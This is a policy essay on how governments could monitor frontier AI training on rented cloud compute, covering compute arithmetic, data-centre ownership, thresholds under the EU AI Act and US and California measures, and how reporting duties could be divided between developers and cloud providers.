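# Monitoring frontier AI training on cloud compute: how to design a regulatory regime that works

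## How large models are trained on rented computers

Frontier AI training is the computing work that produces the most capable AI models. Only a few companies do it at the largest scale, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and some of them do it mostly on rented computers. The cloud provider that rents out the computers knows who is paying and how heavily the chips are being used, but normally not what they are computing. Under a monitoring regime, a government would use what providers know to learn when and where large training runs take place.

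The case for monitoring hardware rather than software is that hardware is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A large stock of chips, by contrast, fills a building, uses a lot of power and is available only to people its owner allows to use it.

### Training, inference and the arithmetic of compute

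A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers. In a training run, the developer passes a large body of data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The developer then refines the trained model, for instance by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of data. Sastry and colleagues call this stage enhancement. It also changes the weights, so it is a form of training. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers.

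The same chips can run training, experiments and inference, so a developer's total compute use gives an outside observer only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, and often a very loose one. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. Within research and development, experiments took more compute in 2024 than the final training runs did.

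The chips are accelerators, which specialise in the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips compete with Nvidia's products. A node is a single computer in a data centre, often with several accelerators. A cluster is a group of nodes linked by a fast network so that they can share one job.

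Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single calculation on two numbers. Four quantities give the total for a training run:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips reach in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. For example, 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%, together perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They reach 10^26 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

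The figure of 10^26 FLOP comes up often because a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used it as a reporting threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass it, in February 2025. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy the cluster in the example for almost five months. Larger runs have probably followed, but developers publish little about them.

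One such chip working alone would need nearly 8,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so developers use many at once. The chips must be linked because they all work on one set of weights and have to keep exchanging results. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest study of cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, describes the typical frontier run of 2024 as using tens of thousands of accelerators, close together on a high-bandwidth network and under a fairly constant load.

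Developers can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve fast enough that a developer would do better to start later. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, though the date could fall anywhere from 2025 to 2029. Further growth in training compute would then have to come from more chips, in bigger clusters or in several clusters working together.

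The formula's result depends on the chip speed used. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a round 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, the formula gives 57 days, so their estimate implies a chip of roughly two thirds that speed. Peak speed also depends on the number format. The H100's specification lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers and about half as many for 16-bit numbers, so two people can disagree by a factor of two about the chip's "peak speed". Regulators who set a limit in FLOP have to specify which figure they mean.

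### Who owns the machines

Frontier developers rent compute from a cloud provider's general stock, use a site that a partner dedicates to them, or use their own data centres.

Cloud providers ordinarily rent out machines from a general stock, billing some customers by the second or the hour and reserving machines for others for days or months. Frontier developers sign longer contracts. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and its main suppliers in 2026 are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is the largest of the newer providers that specialise in AI.

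With dedicated capacity, one developer rents all or nearly all of a site. The clearest case is Amazon's Project Rainier campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. It held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its only or main user.

In the remaining arrangement, the same company owns and uses the computers, as at Meta's Prometheus site. Google DeepMind also works mainly on its parent company's machines.

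All three were among the five largest AI data centres by compute on Epoch AI's list in late November 2026. Capacities are in H100 equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to an H100's. The names of the users come from Epoch AI's data on individual sites.

| Data centre | Owner | Users | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 |
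| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

A single job using all of Colossus 2 would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two days, assuming the same speed and utilisation as in the earlier example.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It is harder to say how much of the world's AI compute is rented. Google reports that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of Google's own Gemini models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

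Based on Epoch AI's central estimates, frontier developers rented a little under half of their compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Cloud partners own virtually all of what OpenAI and Anthropic use, which is 2.9 million of the 6.1 million total. The rented share does not count the cloud deals that Meta had begun to sign. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's figure could be anything from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but rented compute would still be a substantial share of the total anywhere within them.

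These categories are not stable, which matters for any law that relies on them. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre for its own use and in 2026 rented all of it to Anthropic. Meta owns more AI compute than OpenAI rents, yet it also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic is moving towards sites of its own. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), citing the company's stock-market prospectus, describes a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will secure the land and power and manage the data centres while Anthropic leases the compute, for $125.2 billion over five years. Such a partner could be defined as a cloud provider or as a landlord that also manages the site, and a regime that chose the wrong definition could miss one of the largest developers. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by also covering companies that supply compute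 to themselves, so that a company could not avoid a duty by claiming not to be a customer.

### Four levels of information about a job

A cloud provider learns about its customers' work while billing them and maintaining its machines. Heim and colleagues sorted this information into categories, based on interviews with providers and the providers' privacy policies. Two of the categories, customer details and billing data, come from the same commercial records, so combining them leaves four levels.

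*Contract and billing records*, which every provider has, contain the customer's name, address and means of payment, the type and number of machines, and the hours of use. A customer can fake much of the personal information but has little or no chance of altering the record of which machines it rented and for how long. A customer billed for 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example over 30 days could have performed up to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, or about 10^26 at 40% utilisation. The bill does not show whether the chips trained one model or fifty, answered chatbot queries or sat idle.

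*Cluster measurements* cover the machines' power draw and the network traffic between them. Providers also collect these to maintain the service. Machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. A customer could restructure its work to hide this pattern, but Heim and colleagues expect that doing so would reduce performance.

*Chip-level telemetry* measures activity inside the node, namely how busy each accelerator's cores are and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. With these readings, a provider can replace the assumed 40% in the formula with a measured figure. Only some providers collect them. NVIDIA now offers a service called Fleet Intelligence for continuous monitoring of its data-centre chips, but it has described its fleet-monitoring software as opt-in and installed by the customer. The readings may therefore not exist for every cluster, and the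 provider may not have them even when they do.

*The customer's code and data* would settle most questions, but a provider normally has no access to them. Its terms of service forbid it to look at customer data without permission, unless the law or the health of the cluster requires it. Some facts about a run, such as which data went into it or whether the developer tested the model for a particular danger, can be found only in the code and data. Heim and colleagues think confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep code and data unreadable to the provider while the chips process them, could one day let a customer prove such a fact without revealing the rest. They describe the methods as unproven in commercial use.

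This scheme assumes one provider and one customer, but several companies may hold the records. Microsoft rents some accelerators from smaller clouds and rents them on to its own customers, so one company may hold the contract with the developer while another reads the power meter. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud providers, Forlini reports, and none of those providers can see the total. In a developer's own data centre, all four levels belong to the developer, and no outsider has records beyond what the electricity company or a satellite might pick up.

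### What a regulator wants to learn

A regulator needs to know who is training a large model, how much compute they are using, where they are training it, and under which safeguards. A cloud provider's records help answer the first three questions but are almost useless for the fourth, because a power reading doesn't show how a developer guards its weights against theft or what its safety tests found. Only the developer can report that, so a regime also needs developers' reports.

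It is unclear whether a regulator can rely on developers' own reports alone. Heim and colleagues argue that developers have growing incentives to obscure what they do, and that the rules of the time gave governments no practical means, such as random inspections, of catching a false report. Their argument rests on incentives, and they do not document a developer that lied about its compute. There is clearer evidence that the public record is weak. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time. To estimate Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Epoch AI had to rely on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors. The memo put Anthropic at about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while reported spending on cloud compute that year put it at 42%. Epoch AI offers innocent explanations, such as cheaper chips and growth late in the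 year, but cannot tell which is right.

Honest reports can also mislead, because when Microsoft or Amazon runs a developer's model for its own cloud customers, the compute could be counted as either company's. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for it and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks the choice of how to count this compute may change its estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI by 10 to 25%.

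A regulator could check these reports against a cloud provider's records, but the provider would not be a disinterested source. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, compete with it, and buy its products. Forlini notes that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and its need for compute, which is some of the same information a regulator would want from them.

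## Deciding which training runs and which providers to cover

A regulator must first decide which training runs to cover and which companies must report. Lawmakers have used three kinds of threshold, based on the compute used to train a single model, the chip capacity of a data centre, and the size of the developer.

### Compute, capacity and company size

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still gave this threshold in July 2026. In the US, Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and California kept that number in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers. Compute thresholds come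 close to what a regulator wants to know, but only the developer can see the total compute used in training, because a cloud provider can only work out an upper limit from its records.

The remote access rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026, relies on capacity instead. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several linked ones. TPP, the export-control measure of a chip's power, is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

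A capacity threshold is the easiest to apply in advance, because a provider can see from its contracts how much capacity a customer has before the customer runs anything. However, a customer can exceed the threshold without training any model, for instance by running a chatbot. This matters less for the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is aimed at running advanced models as well as training them. The Bureau still had to exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts a user sees, because it did not consider them a comparable threat. A capacity threshold also misses a customer that divides its work among unconnected providers.

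Thresholds based on company size are meant mainly to spare small developers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026 to slow AI development, would use spending instead. Its limits would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over twelve months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). Auditors can check revenue and spending without technical access, and a spending test counts experiments, which are left out of any single model's compute total. But a revenue test misses a well-funded newcomer with nothing to sell yet, and a test of the past year's spending may not cover a fast-growing developer until after its first large run.

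Another gap in SB 27 is that it counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, worry that a company could stay outside the cap by doing its research on smaller models.

| Basis | Examples | Who can observe it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for one model | 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act); 10^26 FLOP (Executive Order 14110, SB 53) | The developer; a provider sees only an upper limit | Dangerous models that need little compute |
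| Capacity supplied | 12,000,000 TPP (remote access rule) | The cloud provider | Customers that divide work among providers |
| Developer's size | $500 million revenue (SB 53); $1 billion research spending (SB 27) | Auditors and tax authorities | New developers; work moved to other firms |

### Converting chip capacity into training compute

A regulator that gives developers a limit in FLOP and providers a limit in TPP has to know how the two compare. For training with 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP divided by 16 is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second. Over a year (about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds), they could complete about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

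With 8-bit numbers, the result doubles to about 1.9 × 10^25. A chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP in both formats, but a count of FLOP doesn't adjust for number length. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore doubles its FLOP, while its provider's capacity, measured in TPP, stays the same.

It takes only about 760 high-end chips to reach 12,000,000 TPP. Perkins Coie, another law firm, equated 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 such chips when it described an earlier export rule, which works out to about 15,800 TPP per chip. The H100's specification gives the same figure, since 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second multiplied by 8 is about 15,800 TPP.

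Epoch AI found that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, so few developers would train for a whole year. In nine months, a customer just below the capacity limit could reach 7 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers or 1.4 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. The capacity limit therefore roughly matches the EU's compute threshold, though a developer using 8-bit numbers could cross that threshold in a long run while staying under the limit. The limit is far stricter than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which the same customer would need more than five years to reach with 8-bit numbers and more than ten with 16-bit numbers.

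### What counts towards a model's total

A compute threshold has little meaning until the regulator specifies which stages of development count towards it. After the main training run, known as pre-training, developers fine-tune the model and improve it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that scored well. Developers may also train on synthetic data, which is generated by another model.

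The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out rules for counting training compute. They do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updated its weights, which includes pre-training and fine-tuning. The Commission also treats any later work by the same developer on a model as part of that model's life, so a developer cannot restart the count by releasing an improved version under a new name.

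The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data is not publicly accessible, even if the developer discards some of it. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must include the compute for all 100. The Commission's list does not mention reinforcement learning, but the compute used for its weight updates plainly counts. The model's attempts during training are in effect private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count too. SB 53 avoids this doubt by naming reinforcement learning in its definition.

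Developers may exclude safety tests and other evaluations from a model's compute total, so testing a model more thoroughly does not push it over the threshold. They may also exclude experiments that produced only knowledge, generating synthetic data that is now public, and training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning. The most consequential exclusion is for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the new model's total.

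An invented example shows how much the rules matter. A developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, on 6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For large language models the Commission accepts the approximation

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

which gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Generating a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one. If the developer used an older model of the same size to write 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, that adds 1.2 × 10^24. Reinforcement learning on 2 trillion tokens of attempts adds 0.8 × 10^24 to generate them and 2.4 × 10^24 to train on them. The total is 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP. On pre-training alone the model would be comfortably below the EU threshold, and on the full count it is above.

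This model's estimate could still fall on either side of the threshold, because the Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported figure. An honest developer could report 9 × 10^24 and stay within the margin. Developers also have to make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, when they may not know how much reinforcement learning will follow. If that estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold.

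Developers can instead estimate compute from their chips and hours of use, with the same formula a provider would apply to its own records. The provider's figure will usually be higher than an honest developer's because the provider cannot separate safety tests and failed experiments from the rest of the work. A gap between the two figures is therefore not by itself evidence of a false report.

### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

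Compute thresholds are based on the idea that models trained with more compute are more capable and that more capable models can do more harm, but both relationships are loose.

Better algorithms weaken the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's checks of its own estimates show how far the two can diverge. When a developer publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch AI often infers the compute from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU threshold of 10^25, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model trained with almost five times its compute.

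These gaps existed between models of roughly the same period, and they widen as methods improve. Lifland and colleagues think a new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can probably outperform larger models several months older. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but if it is right, a fixed threshold exempts models more capable than some it once covered.

Distillation is a more direct way around the rules, since it gives a new model some of the parent model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The regime can still work if it covers the parent model. But the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before release, so a parent that is never released may escape the rules that apply to models distilled from it. A regime that covers training runs, whether or not the developer releases the resulting model, would avoid this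 gap.

Compute used at inference is harder to deal with because it does not count toward the training total. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before answering, and they do better with more compute. Epoch AI therefore declined to infer the training compute of o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from their scores. Two copies of the same model can also differ in capability depending on how much compute each user runs them with, yet both fall on the same side of any training-compute threshold.

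The second link, from capability to harm, fails for specialised models. Sastry and colleagues say that one limit of compute governance is that some narrow models have dangerous capabilities but need little compute, and they give specialised military AI as an example of a risk that calls for other measures. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover models trained mainly on biological sequence data by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations for them, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. A developer can reach 10^23 in 90 days with about 33 H100s. No provider could distinguish a job of that size from its ordinary business, so enforcing the threshold would depend almost entirely on what developers chose to report.

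The main reply to these objections is that compute is easy to use as a first filter. Developers plan and reserve it in advance, before anyone can measure the model's capabilities. The Commission adds that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The EU uses that number only as a starting point. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, although it carries the burden of proof and cannot rely on the safeguards it has added. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

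Defenders of thresholds also say that regulators can update them. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Sastry and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of any compute-based control. Neither settles whether the threshold should rise or fall, which depends on the aim. If the aim is to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, because developers will need less compute for the same ability. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, it should rise as the largest runs grow. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the figure, but the Act gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend it, which favours lowering it. By July 2026 the Commission had not changed the threshold, although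 the largest known run already used about 50 times that much compute.

On balance, the objections are stronger against laws that restrict models than against a regime that only monitors training. A restriction based on compute can hold back a harmless model and miss a dangerous one. If a monitoring regime covers a harmless model, the developer only has to file a report. The serious failure for monitoring is missing a dangerous model that takes little compute to train, and adjusting the threshold will not make such a model visible to cloud providers.

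### How many models and firms each threshold covers

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of them. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceeded the threshold. Two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

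Counts for 2026 have to come from forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Steady growth from Epoch AI's count of 33 to that range would mean roughly 55 to 85 models by the end of 2026, 15 to 40 of them new that year. At the 2025 average of almost three models per developer, that total would come from about 20 to 30 firms, or fewer if the largest developers account for most of the growth.

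Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. If each firm had three of these models, there would be about ten firms, which a small specialist office could follow closely. By the start of 2030, the paper projects over 200 models, with a range of 61 to 528.

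A regulator would see more than these figures show. They include only announced models that Epoch AI considers notable, whereas a monitoring regime is partly meant to find unannounced runs. They also count a base model and its later refinements as one model. If the law treated each refined version as a new model, the regulator would receive many more reports about the same developers.

The counts rise so quickly because the largest training runs keep growing, by 4.6-fold each year in Epoch AI's central scenario. At that pace, today's largest run will be only a tenth the size of the largest in about 18 months. A threshold set just below the frontier soon covers models that many companies can afford to train.

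A regulator could instead tie the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the largest known run. Historically, about three notable models a year have been above that level, and Epoch AI projects 11 for 2030 if the trend continues. The workload would stay manageable. But developers do not publish the size of their runs, so a company could not tell whether it was covered unless the regulator announced a figure in FLOP, perhaps once a year, based on the reports it receives. The regulator would also have to accept that models drop out of the regime as the frontier advances, even though they are no less capable.

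A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, reviewed annually, looks like the better starting point for monitoring in 2026. It covers roughly ten firms, while the EU threshold covers two or three times as many and already includes models far from the frontier. The EU threshold would make more sense for a regime aimed at absolute levels of capability, if the regulator had enough staff.

### Which providers to cover

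Providers need a separate threshold because they can't see a model's total training compute. The natural way to set it is to find the smallest cluster that could complete a run the regime covers. That size depends on how long the developer is prepared to wait and on the number format. The minimum sizes below assume H100s running at 40% of their specified peak speed.

| Training compute | 90 days, 16-bit | Nine months, 16-bit | Nine months, 8-bit |
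|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 chips | 1,070 chips | 530 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 chips | 10,700 chips | 5,300 chips |

Heim and colleagues reached a higher figure, 60,000 H100s for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, because they assumed slower chips and lower utilisation. A regulator setting a minimum number of chips should assume fast chips and high utilisation, since a cut-off based on average performance would miss the most efficient runs.

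Executive Order 14110 had a separate reporting threshold for clusters, set at a peak of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. About 100,000 H100s reach that peak with 16-bit numbers, and they could complete 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model, in a month. A cluster a fifth of that size could do the same work in five months. A developer willing to train more slowly could therefore have avoided reporting its cluster, though it would still have had to report the model.

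A cut-off of about 5,000 H100 equivalents per cluster would fit a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The world had around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and five companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute a few months earlier. If that share has held, everyone else has about 6 million, enough for at most about 1,100 clusters of that size. The real number must be much smaller, because many of those chips are in far larger clusters or in small ones. A cut-off of 530 H100 equivalents, to match the EU threshold, would raise the maximum to about 11,000 clusters.

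A rule that named only the five largest owners would leave out CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, the owner of Colossus 2. Cluster size is a better criterion than company size because it covers a small firm with one very large site and leaves out a big firm whose machines are all in small sites. The regulator also has to treat linked sites as one cluster, as the remote access rule does. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether those sites might count together, and to consider keeping the compute that serves customers from the listed countries separate. If the rule on linked sites is vague, a provider can describe its linked sites as separate clusters to stay below the limit.

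The same cut-off exempts most universities without mentioning them. A university with 500 H100s could complete at most about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP in nine months, even with 8-bit numbers, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. Exempting universities explicitly would be riskier, because a commercial developer could then place its run with an academic partner. Sastry and colleagues likewise propose, as their first safeguard, excluding small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from governance.

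Computing unrelated to AI is harder to exclude. A national laboratory can run scientific simulations on more accelerators than many AI companies own, so its data centre would exceed any sensible capacity limit. The EU can exclude a model that only predicts the weather, even one trained with 10^24 FLOP, because the developer has to explain what the model does. A cloud provider knows only what the customer tells it and what it can observe of the job from outside. One workable compromise is to include such a laboratory in the register of large clusters but require reports only on its AI training.

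Small firms that adapt other companies' models need a different kind of protection, since they start from a model that may already be over the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a firm that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is what about 1,100 H100s can do in 90 days, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Even above that level, the firm has to document only its own changes and the new training data. The rule is lenient, given how much a developer can improve a model after pre-training, but a lower fraction would cover many firms whose changes are trivial.

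A developer could get around a cut-off for providers by renting several clusters of 4,000 chips from different small providers and linking them, though training would be slower. To address this, small providers could keep their existing billing records for a fixed period and produce them on request, while only providers with large clusters send regular reports. This would be less expensive than lowering the cut-off for everyone.

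## Dividing the duties among developers, cloud providers and regulators

The developer knows what it is training and the cloud provider knows how many chips the developer has rented, but the regulator knows neither until someone reports it. Most laws so far require the developer to report and place no duties on the provider, so the regulator has no second source to check the developer's report against.

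### Four roles for a cloud provider

Heim and colleagues list four things a cloud provider could do for a regulator: secure its systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce rules against them. A government can impose any of these without the others.

*Securing* means protecting models and data from theft or sabotage. One duty would be to isolate each customer's work from every other customer's. Providers already do much of this because customers expect it. Heim and colleagues judge the usual measures good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against skilled and persistent ones. They compare a stricter legal minimum to the American rules for data centres that hold health records or arms-related data. Providers can't secure a model alone, because the developer controls its own staff's access to it.

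*Record keeping* could require providers to store, for a fixed number of years, records of which customer used which chips and for how long. Providers wouldn't have to analyse them. The records matter most after something goes wrong, when investigators need to connect a model to the company that trained it. Heim and colleagues consider this the easiest role, because providers already keep most of the records.

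*Verifying* takes more effort. Suppose a customer declares that it will use a large cluster to train several small models, each below the compute threshold. The provider would have to check whether the pattern of use fits that declaration and refer any mismatch to the regulator. Heim and colleagues would accept spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the rest. They think providers can probably verify a customer's identity, the broad type of a large job and the compute it used.

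*Enforcing* could mean refusing to supply compute for a covered run until the customer proves it has notified the government. Providers can also close a customer's account, which is technically simple and is something they already do when customers break their terms of service. Stopping a particular model is much harder because the provider can't see which model a chip is running. A provider ordered to stop one dangerous model might therefore have to cut off everything else the customer runs, including products the public is using.

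Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the government as separate from the four roles. A provider could perform all four and send the government nothing until it received a warrant or found a violation, and they think this will often be the right arrangement. Customers lose little privacy when the provider keeps the records, whereas routine reports give the government the same information. However, a regulator that receives no reports doesn't know whose records to ask for. Heim and colleagues accept that governments may want providers to report large training runs without being asked. A monitoring regime can hardly work without some routine reporting from someone.

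### Who should report

The simplest arrangement is for developers to report their own runs, with nobody checking. This is cheap and in principle has the widest coverage, because only the developer knows about every run, including those on its own machines and those split among several providers. Its weakness is that a developer loses nothing by staying silent if nobody can find out, which leaves only honest developers with the burden of complying.

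If only cloud providers report, the regulator no longer depends on the developer's honesty, but it learns nothing about runs in developers' own data centres. A run divided among several providers looks like several smaller jobs. Providers also have to judge which jobs are training, often without enough information. They have mixed motives, because they annoy their best customers if they report too much and risk a penalty if they report too little.

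When the developer and the cloud provider report separately, the regulator can compare the two accounts. This takes more work than a single report, but the provider's report can be limited to the customer's name, the number and type of chips, and the hours of use. The provider doesn't have to decide whether the customer crossed a compute threshold. A developer that wants to hide a run has to persuade its provider to file a false report too, or disguise what it is doing.

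To compare the errors, suppose 200 customers rent enough chips for a covered run, and 20 of them carry one out in a given year.

- If only developers report and 17 of the 20 do so, the regulator misses three runs.
- If only providers report, and their test for training catches 90% of covered runs and wrongly flags 10% of the other customers, the regulator misses two runs. It also receives 18 false alarms along with 18 correct reports.
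- If both report, the regulator misses a run only when the developer is silent and the provider's test fails as well. With unrelated failures, that would happen to 10% of three runs, or about one run every three years.

In practice the failures would be related, because a developer that hides a run from the regulator will probably disguise it from its provider too. If the provider's test caught only half of the disguised runs, the regulator would miss one or two a year, still about half as many as with developers' reports alone. There would still be 18 false alarms, but the regulator could clear many of them by asking the customers what they were doing.

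A comparison works less well when a developer reports too low a figure. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples for 60 days and reports a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below a threshold of 10^26. At 40% utilisation, the chips performed about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer can say that the rest went to experiments and inference, which may be true, so the regulator needs an account of that work to interpret the gap. Heim and colleagues suggest that developers could give this account to the provider, which would compare it with actual use and pass on only the inconsistencies.

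| | Developer alone | Provider alone | Both, compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every run, if developers are honest | Rented compute only; divided runs look small | Every run, with a check on the rented ones |
| Cost | Lowest | Providers must judge each large job | Highest in total, but the provider's report can be short |
| Incentives | Silence pays if nobody can detect it | Providers may protect customers or report everyone | Hiding a run takes collusion or disguise |
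| Typical error | Missed runs | False alarms and missed runs | Mismatches with innocent explanations |

Separate reports are the best of these arrangements wherever an independent provider exists. They would also allow a form of enforcement that takes little work. The regulator could give each developer a receipt for its notification, and the provider could ask to see the receipt before handing over a cluster large enough for a covered run. A developer could still claim that it wasn't planning to train anything, but that would be a specific statement that the regulator could later prove false.

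### What lawmakers have chosen

Only two of the ten measures in the table clearly put monitoring duties on compute suppliers, and neither is in force. For the bills, "none described" means the published summaries and analyses mention no such duty. A bill's full text could still contain one, and the drafts may change.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Duty on whoever supplies the compute |
|---|---|---|
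| Executive Order 14110 (US) | Revoked January 2025 | Report large clusters and, once a rule was in place, foreign customers' large training runs |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Identify customers, assess their plans, keep records, be able to shut down their work |
| AI Act (EU) | In force | None to report training runs |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | None |
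| MONITOR Act (US) | Introduced in the Senate | None described |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | None described |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Revised bill, not passed | None described |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Unveiled September 2026, not passed | None described |
| SB 27 (California) | Introduced December 2026 | None described |

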